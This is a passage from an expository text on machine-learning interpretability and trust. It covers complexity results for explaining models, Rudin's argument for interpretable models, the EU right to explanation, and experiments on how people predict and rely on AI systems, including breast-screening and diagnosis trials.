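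*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for different kinds of model. Its linear model is a single unit with a cut-off, and a two-class naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no features has the same form. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

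| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the rest does the model accept? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

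The results mostly support the usual view that linear models are easier to interpret than networks. The exception is the last question, which is equally hard to answer exactly for both, although a computer can quickly approximate the answer for linear models. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same gap between linear models and networks for statements such as "the bank would have refused you even if you had earned more". Whether linear models or trees are easier to interpret depends on the question.

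Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest change is easier to find for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, using a finer scale of difficulty and an assumption that nobody has proved.

These results describe how hard the questions are for a computer in the worst case. The three-unit XOR network belongs to the hard class, but a person can answer all four questions about it in a minute. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's decision on a long report, but that reason might contain 2,000 words. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

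Linear models also lose their advantage in one realistic situation, when a neural network is used to rule out impossible inputs. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, even impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. Leaving out impossible combinations could make the reasons shorter, but this requires a way to identify them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if a network is used for this, explaining even a linear model becomes about as hard as explaining the network.

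### Should people use explained black boxes at all?

In a 2019 journal article, Cynthia Rudin argued for replacing black boxes with interpretable models, first because a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation agreed with the black box in every case, it would be an equally accurate model that people could understand, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong for hers.

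This is a strong objection to LIME and to treating SHAP values as predictions, as the prescription example shows. But an explanation can leave out most of a model without being wrong about it. A sufficient reason is much shorter than the model and has no exceptions. "You would have been accepted without the unpaid bill" can be exactly true of a network too, and a bank can check it by running the network again without the bill. The complexity results show how hard it can be to find the best such statement, not how hard it is to test a particular one.

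Rudin also argues that even a faithful explanation may contain too little information to be useful. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces much the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin argues that an interpretable model avoids both problems because its explanation is the computation itself. It also lets a judge see which facts the model has already counted, so she can add what she knows from elsewhere. This holds if the judge can read the model, but people can fail to notice that a naive Bayes table counts the same evidence twice, even though the table is a perfectly faithful explanation. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) add in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* that a simplified account may sometimes be better. For example, a physician can explain the technical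 steps that led to a diagnosis to a colleague, but gives the patient only the main findings.

Rudin finally argues that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy if the features are meaningful, as they are in a loan application. Her general reason is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This justifies looking for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

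Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks. COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret, and the program itself may be fairly simple.

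Rich Caruana and colleagues provide more direct evidence with models like the one for pneumonia, which add together a separate curve for each feature and extra terms for some pairs of features. When the data had a moderate number of meaningful features, these models were about as accurate as neural networks, and physicians could see and remove the misleading term for asthma. But no interpretable model comes close to deep networks at recognising photographs or writing text, where the raw features are pixels and words.

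Even with a few meaningful features, a model can be too simple. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a standard test problem where the answer depends partly on whether two features are equal. Naive Bayes could not learn this rule and got their example wrong, while a combination of many decision trees got the example right. A developer who already knew the rule could add equality as a feature, but she would then have little need for a computer to find the rule.

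Rudin's argument is convincing for many loan and bail decisions. A lender that uses a network should at least have to show that a simpler model does worse. For tasks with no interpretable model of similar quality, people have to choose between an imperfect explanation, a less accurate system and no system.

### What European law requires

A person may have a legal right to an explanation whichever kind of model a company uses. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet's only explanation was that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it provided also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

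The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2019 an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information. The company had claimed that the information it withheld was a trade secret, and it gave her nothing more after the ruling. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data, the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

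The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and she had to be able to tell which of her data the company had used. The company could not meet these requirements by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, and it could not refuse to explain because the calculation was too complicated.

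The Court requires an explanation to be, in this section's terms, both faithful and intelligible to people. A bank that handed over a naive Bayes table with 13,770 entries would be giving a faithful explanation that people could not understand. The judgment does not mention SHAP or LIME, but an easy-to-read table from either method would not be enough if it misdescribed the actual procedure.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the question in the table above about the smallest change that would alter the result. A computer can answer that question quickly for a linear model. Finding the smallest change may be impractical for a network, but the company can easily test a few changes that matter to the applicant, such as a lower card balance. To do this properly, it would have to run the model again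 with the changed data, because reading the answer off a table of Shapley values would not be safe, as the prescription example shows.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

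The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that since a 2023 judgment a credit score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A patient would probably not have this right if a physician considered a network's advice but made the final decision, although the advice may have influenced the treatment just as much.

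## Anticipating what a system will do

After a bank tells an applicant why it refused her, she may want to predict what its program would decide if she paid off her credit card and applied again. A true account of the first decision may not be enough to predict the second. Researchers can check such predictions against the program's output, which makes prediction a stricter test of understanding than asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them.

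In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output, as when a physician wonders how a program will classify her next patient. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts what the output would be if the input were changed, as in the loan applicant's question.

People should find it easier to predict how changing an input would affect the output of an additive model than that of a deep network. For example, paying off a credit card changes an additive model's total by the same amount whatever else is in a borrower's record.

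### Knowing the task, the model and its mistakes

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between knowing a task, knowing a model and knowing the model's errors. A radiologist who can tell which X-rays show a tumour knows the task, and a developer who can predict which X-rays her program will label "tumour" knows the model. A hospital most needs to know where the program's labels are wrong, but neither the radiologist nor the developer necessarily knows this.

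With two classes, anyone who sees the program's answer and knows it is wrong also knows the right one. So an explanation that exposed errors by itself would also have to reveal the right answer. But methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from the model, and the model's answer is already its best estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that people can learn about the model from these explanations, but not about the task or the model's errors unless they contribute some knowledge of their own. For example, readers of a table showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia can recognize a likely error only if they know that asthma is bad for the lungs.

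Most simulation experiments test people's knowledge of the model. The loan applicant needs this knowledge because the bank will act on the program's answer whether or not it is right. A physician also needs to know when to expect a wrong answer.

### Running a small model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The inputs were two to five numbers with names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could use outside knowledge. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, much as naive Bayes does with two classes.

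Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. They then saw the same input with one number slightly changed, and gave the new answer. They could look at their earlier working but were given no blanks for repeating the calculation. Someone who guessed would have been right half the time on either question.

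| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These figures cover the 930 people who said they had tried their best and who passed a simple addition test. Their answers about the network on the changed input were not significantly better than chance.

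The percentages overstate how many participants worked out the answer, because a guess is right half the time. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of people had worked it out. The corresponding figures for the first input are about 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Most people apparently made a mistake, even though a sum of five products is well within the human window and they had a worksheet to help them.

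Some of the tree's advantage may come from its simpler presentation. The worksheet's last step for the logistic regression was to put the total into a formula with an exponent and check whether the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so participants could have skipped the formula and looked at the total's sign.

Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations each model performed. In their example tree, an input that passed through 5 levels took 17 operations, and one that passed through 10 took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Slack and colleagues also report in the paper's summary that accuracy fell as operations increased, but this was clear only for trees. They suggest that people may struggle with more than 100 operations. Only networks required that many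 in their experiment, so the difficulty could come from something else about networks.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

People who use a model every day are more likely to estimate its output than to calculate it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's predictions. The two versions gave the same predictions for all the ordinary apartments.

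In the first two experiments, participants guessed each prediction before they saw it. People who could see the two weights came closest, and people who could see all eight were further off than even those who saw no weights. The eight weights may have been harder to use than the 15-row hip-fracture table that physicians liked because these participants had to estimate a sum, while the physicians read a finished one.

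The test also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A linear model gives a bathroom the same value however many bedrooms there are, so the model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, although they are of little use to someone with one bedroom. Participants who saw the model's weights had the information to spot this, but they corrected the price less than those who did not see them.

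Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this on 800 new participants, some of whom saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again made smaller corrections when they saw the weights. There was no clear difference among people who saw the message, or in an earlier experiment where participants had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

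People may also have more trouble noticing where a model's rule fails if they adopt the rule as their own. In a pilot study, participants who had seen the model's two weights started to price new apartments much as the model would, even before they saw its prediction.

The researchers still used the weights to design the apartment with three bathrooms, by looking for a case that the model would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. So a person can foresee this error from the weights if she looks for it, but the participants' task was to price one apartment after another.

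### Guessing a sum of many words

A text classifier has far more than eight features. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was a linear model with a weight for each word, so it added up evidence as naive Bayes does. The other was BERT, a deep language network. The linear model was right 88% of the time and BERT 90%, while people are right about 60% of the time.

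The 173 participants first guessed how a classifier had labelled a review. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident, and could watch its output change as they typed. Some also saw highlights showing how much each word had counted. After every two practice reviews, they did one test review without highlights, for 20 practice and 10 test reviews in total. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the output for about 225 different texts.

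This practice hardly helped participants predict the models' output. Those who saw the linear model's weights guessed its label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who never saw them and 50% for random guessing. For BERT, the figure was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with different kinds of explanation, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

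People were better at changing the output than at predicting it. When they could see the linear model's weights, they reversed its decision in 37% of the reviews, compared with 8% for people who could not. On the test reviews, where nobody had highlights, the figures were 16% and 15%. Participants who had practised with the weights still lowered the model's confidence slightly more, by 8.9 points instead of 5.9. The evidence for this last difference is uncertain, because the paper reports a stronger significance level in the text than in the table.

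Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and the explanation drawn from this model helped people most with BERT. People who had practised with the model's weights and a list of the 20 words that counted most for each class reversed BERT's decision on the test reviews 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had practised without explanations. LIME gave no such advantage. Even with the word lists, people guessed BERT's label only 56% of the time.

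Knowing a few words that push the total up or down helps a person change a decision, but predicting one requires knowing how all the words balance out. Participants apparently learned some of the weights but could not combine them in their heads. This is a serious problem for the claim that people understand additive models because each contribution is visible. However, the participants were working from memory, so the result does not show that the weights are useless to someone who can look them up and add them.

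Kulesza and colleagues got much better results from users of EluciDebug, but those users had a chart of the important words during the test. The program had also learned from only three short messages, and words such as "tennis" are obviously connected to the topic. In the hotel reviews, "my" and "family" counted as signs of a fake, which few people would guess. An additive model seems predictable when it has few features, their effects make sense to people, and people can see the numbers.

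### Do explanations make networks predictable?

In experiments on explanations, a person can predict a network's answers without understanding the network. If she sees LIME's weights for a review and their total, she can read off the answer. If the network is usually right, she can also score well by always giving the correct label. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to rule out both strategies.

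Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's output and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered versions of the examples, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. Both networks were normally right more than 80% of the time, but Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. In the forward test, a student who always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

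Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted 70% of the outputs in the forward tests and 63% in the counterfactual tests, so they had evidently learned something about the networks from examples alone.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points. Showing them a prototype, the most similar case the network had learned, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other effects was clear, including that of a combination of four methods. The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits. It could also have found benefits that don't exist, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, by type of data and by type of test. About one would be expected to look significant by chance even if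 no explanation worked.

One film review shows why even a sensible explanation may not help. The network rated "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the review as negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and "rich with human events" to "vibrant with devoid events". A method called Anchor, which looks for words that make the original answer very likely, had picked out "bittersweet". That helps a student predict the rating if the word stays, but here it had been removed. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words in its explanation, with no sign that changing them would reverse the decision. After seeing explanations, students predicted the network's rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

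The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the network gave its answer, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about the praise from the physicians in Ljubljana, who said they liked naive Bayes explanations but never had to use them to predict anything.

### Expecting a machine to think like a person

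People who know nothing about how a system works often base their expectations of it on their experience of other people. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, calls the habit of expecting artificial intelligence to work like human intelligence "cognitive anthropomorphism". It can be a reasonable starting point, as it was for the people who guessed how a network would label Zhou and Firestone's strange patterns.

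Mueller compares image classifiers with psychologists' findings on how people categorise things. People usually call an unfamiliar dog a dog, and name the breed only if they recognise it. One popular classifier learned 1,000 categories, including more than 100 dog breeds but no general category for dogs, so it had to name a breed for every dog it recognised. We would assume that a friend who said "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" knew about dogs, but the same label from this classifier may be little more than a guess.

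Mueller notes that image classifiers are affected when an object appears in a line drawing, at an odd angle or against a background where it doesn't belong. People recognise objects despite these changes, so someone who sees a classifier recognise a hammer on a workbench may expect it to recognise the same hammer on a bed. A classifier may also get a picture from its training data wrong. People can recognise thousands of pictures after seeing each of them once, so they may expect a classifier to recognise every picture it was trained on.

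Mueller's paper comments on the classifiers of its time and does not measure how often people make these assumptions. A chatbot that accepts pictures can answer "dog", so the example about breeds applies less to newer systems. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded what looks like the same habit with a much simpler model, which only adds up bathrooms and square feet. Participants who could not see the weights underestimated the price the model would give the apartment with three bathrooms. They seem to have assumed that the model would find the apartment as odd as they did.

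### From one answer to the next

People who use a chatbot have to decide for themselves which tasks it can handle, usually from only a few of its earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people make this judgement. In each, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

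When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most participants did not change their estimates. The changes people did make followed consistent patterns. They were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question could make them doubt the model on a hard one, but a right answer made little difference. These are sensible rules for judging a student, because someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus.

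These rules do not always hold for language models. Llama 2 70B answered a question about household saving correctly but got a short arithmetic problem wrong. It solved a puzzle about three football players swapping positions, then failed on an almost identical one. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify the clearly immoral act when one person stabbed somebody and another took away his son's games. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

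Because of such gaps, a more capable model can give a user worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with all three kinds. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. She will use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it makes no mistakes.

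Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched its answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.57. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

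This reversal is small, and the expectations were estimates from a program that Vafa and colleagues had trained on people's responses. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the scores depend almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong. They imply that people would have given either model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The evidence better supports the claim that people are too hopeful about both models than the claim that they are more wrong about GPT-4.

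In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models' mistakes with people's judgements of difficulty. The models tended to do better on questions that people find easier. But at every level of difficulty, the larger, more heavily trained models made some mistakes, and people could not be counted on to notice them. An accountant who checked only a model's hardest calculations would therefore miss some of its errors. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the research, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert says that human supervision is not the solution, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

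Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the examples show that such errors occurred but not how often. These models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. GPT-5.1's readings of the gradually changing Japanese character are a more recent example of answers people would not expect, but one task is not enough to judge how well people anticipate the models of 2026. Vafa and colleagues point out that people's expectations may also change as they get to know the models.

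### Which errors people foresee

With an additive classifier, people can foresee errors that come from one feature whose meaning they know. A user of EluciDebug who sees that "Canadian" counts towards hockey can predict that the system may misclassify a message about a Canadian baseball player. People are much less likely to foresee errors that come from several features together, such as counting the same evidence twice, overpricing an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, or letting hundreds of weakly weighted words outweigh stronger evidence. To predict the first two, a reader also has to know how the features are related in the world, which the table of weights doesn't show.

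People can foresee some of a deep network's errors from examples of its output, as the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment did. They can also expect mistakes on cases that are hard for people. But they struggle to foresee failures on cases that seem easy, especially just after the network has solved a harder one. Knowing the network's procedure can make up for this. Quirke and Barez predicted which sums their small network would get wrong because they knew how far it could carry a digit. They had to analyze the network's internals to learn this, whereas someone who wants to know how much a linear model adds to a house's price for each bathroom only has to look up one number.

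## Trusting decisions one cannot follow

People often have to act on a program's answer even though they could not have predicted it and cannot follow how the program reached it. A physician with a sick patient can't wait for somebody to analyse a network's internals. She has to decide whether to trust the program in general, and whether to follow its advice for this patient.

Trust in a program is the attitude of expecting good answers from it and being willing to depend on them, while reliance is behaviour, such as prescribing the drug it recommends. A physician may rely on a program she distrusts because her hospital requires it or she has no time to do anything else. The operators at IJmuiden at first overrode their computer too often and later not often enough, so raising or lowering their trust would not have solved the problem. They lacked calibrated reliance, which means following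 a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a physician and a program each judge whether 100 patients have appendicitis. The program judges 90 correctly and the physician 80. They disagree about 22 patients, of whom the program judges 16 correctly and the physician six. If she always follows the program, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, about 85 do. If she could always tell which of them was right, 96 would. She improves on the program only if more than half of her overrides are correct, and knowing that the program is 90% accurate does not help her identify the six patients whom only she judged correctly.

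*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects physicians' reasoning and describes calibrated reliance as a way of working. The physician forms her own hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one item of evidence, and checks any disagreement. This is sensible advice, but a physician could follow all of it and still override the system in the wrong cases.

### The argument from reliability

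The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a more general version of the argument in 2021. In their view, a person is justified in believing a program's output if a reliable process produced it, and she can have evidence of reliability without being able to see how the process works. In outline:

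1. A person may rely on a process if she has good evidence that it usually gives the right answer in cases like hers.
2. Testing can provide this evidence even for a program that nobody understands.
3. She may therefore rely on such a program without understanding it.

Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not settle what a physician should do. A program may correctly predict that an operation offers the best chance of survival, and the patient may still reasonably refuse it.

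The weak point of the first premise is the phrase "cases like hers". Conditions differ between hospitals, so a program that did well in its developers' tests may do badly elsewhere. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Physicians had not noticed, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. London could fairly reply that the hospitals broke his rule, since they had no good evidence that the program was reliable. If so, his rule requires each hospital to test the program on its own patients and to keep testing it.

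Rare cases weaken the second premise, because a good overall score can hide poor results for uncommon diseases. One of the classifiers that Provan and Singh tried on patients with abdominal pain was right about 70% of the time when the true diagnosis was certain. Two of the 19 possible diagnoses made up about two thirds of these cases, and it got about 89% of those right, which implies that it was right only about 30% of the time for the other 17. More testing reduces this uncertainty slowly. If a program makes no mistakes on 30 patients with a rare disease, its true error rate for that disease could still be as high as one in ten, since a program with that error rate would make no mistakes on 30 patients about 4% of the time.

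A test can also measure the wrong thing. Another program that Sánchez discusses selected patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs, which it did well. But American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients who needed the care, an error that comparing predicted and actual costs could not reveal.

Thorough testing of a program does not settle who is responsible for its mistakes. According to Sánchez, a physician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Citing an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, Sánchez also reports that England's public health service now faces its first negligence claims in which AI may have been a factor. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting a recommendation beyond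 the fact that the system made it. Evidence that the system did well in tests at the doctor's own hospital would presumably count.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Sudden abdominal pain can come from appendicitis, which may need surgery within hours, or from something that will pass by itself. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared a naive Bayes program with physicians on 304 patients in Leeds during their treatment. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

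The program used findings that every physician knows, such as vomiting or fever, and its numbers came from counting. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes a related trial in which the counts came from 600 earlier patients. A surgeon in Leeds could therefore have understood any entry in the table. But the best reason to trust the program was the comparison, which a surgeon could appreciate just as well without ever having seen the table.

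The physicians also performed better during the trial. In a follow-up report, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks state that the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and that far fewer abdominal operations found nothing wrong. After the trial ended in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels. De Dombal and his colleagues suggest that the physicians had benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from having to describe each patient in the form the computer needed. Physicians can benefit in both ways without understanding naive Bayes or following its advice.

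A later trial at several British hospitals had similar results. The accuracy of physicians' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, the proportion of appendicitis patients with a burst appendix halved, and deaths fell by 22%. The trial introduced the forms, the feedback and the program together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The program was less accurate at other hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, where it was right 48% to 59% of the time. An amended version was right 56% to 62% of the time, and the clinicians 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The Scottish patients may have differed from those in Leeds, or their physicians may have recorded symptoms differently. A Scottish physician could not have told from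 the table that its numbers didn't fit her patients, because each number would still have looked medically plausible.

Sutton's result is compatible with the later trial's success because he measured the program's answers, while the trial measured what happened to physicians and patients. A hospital could have had good reason to adopt the whole procedure, including the forms and feedback, even if its physicians had good reason to ignore the program's diagnosis.

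### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of a program called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were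 told to turn the marks on only after finishing their own reading.

With the program's help, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. They recalled 772 healthy women for further tests, compared with 765, and did 44% fewer readings.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, which was within that limit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction, which commentators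 often quote, was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity was clearer, with screening finding 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

The radiologists did not know how the network calculated its scores, but they knew that a score showed how a woman's risk compared with that of other women in the programme, and they could judge each mark for themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores and more common among high ones should raise fewer false alarms at low scores and look harder at high ones. In Bayesian terms, the network supplies a prior and the radiologist adds her own evidence, but both come from the same image. If a faint shadow has already raised the score and she counts it again, she makes the same mistake as a naive Bayes classifier that treats "invoice" and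 "payment" as independent evidence.

Readers in the trial were told to recall any woman whose examination scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they overruled the program about 400 times. Since the number of false alarms barely rose, most of these decisions were probably right, though some of the women may have had cancers that appeared later.

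The radiologists' trust may have grown with experience. The program's help increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% among all the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the program, and perhaps came to trust it more as they found out which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain the difference. Like the physicians in Leeds, these radiologists could regularly check a program's advice against outcomes, and this may have helped them more than any explanation of how it worked.

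This evidence is strong, but it supports relying on one program used in a particular way. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who notes that the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. The procedure matters too. In a trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the number of cancers found hardly changed. The benefit for rare cancers remains uncertain even in a trial of this size. Radiologists with the program found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, and those without it found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a woman with this kind of cancer cannot assume that the average improvement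 applies to her.

### Is there a double standard?

Radiologists can't explain how they pick out a shadow, yet hospitals employ them based on their training and results. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand a full account of a program's workings apply a double standard. We ask a judge for her reasons, meaning what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, rather than a description of what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think programs should be explained in the same practical way.

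Evidence that people often misreport their own reasons supports this argument. So does an experiment that Sánchez cites, in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People are also harder to test than programs. A bank can rerun its program with only the applicant's postcode changed, but it can't have a loan officer forget an applicant and decide afresh.

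Uwe Peters replied in 2023 that the reasons people give for a decision can also shape their later ones. Suppose a loan officer says he refused an applicant because of an unpaid bill. His colleagues will expect him to refuse the next applicant with an unpaid bill, and to accept the first if she pays hers and had no other problem. He knows this, so he has a motive to make his later decisions fit what he said. Even if he partly invented the explanation, it can become true of those decisions. A program that produces an explanation has no such motive, and its next decision will come from the same weights as before.

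This is a good reason to value explanations from people, but only if somebody keeps track of the reasons they give. An officer who never sees the same colleague twice can give a different reason every time. Programs lack this pressure to be consistent, but institutions can create some of it. If a bank publishes the reasons its program uses, the bank is committed to them, and a regulator can compare them with later decisions and make the bank change the program to correct any mismatch.

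Zerilli and colleagues are right that hospitals should not require more insight into a network than into a surgeon. There is still a practical reason to test programs more strictly. The sepsis program made the same mistakes in hundreds of hospitals, whereas a surgeon with a bad habit harms only her own patients.

### Following wrong advice

A good track record can make people rely on a program too much. Sánchez describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

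| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

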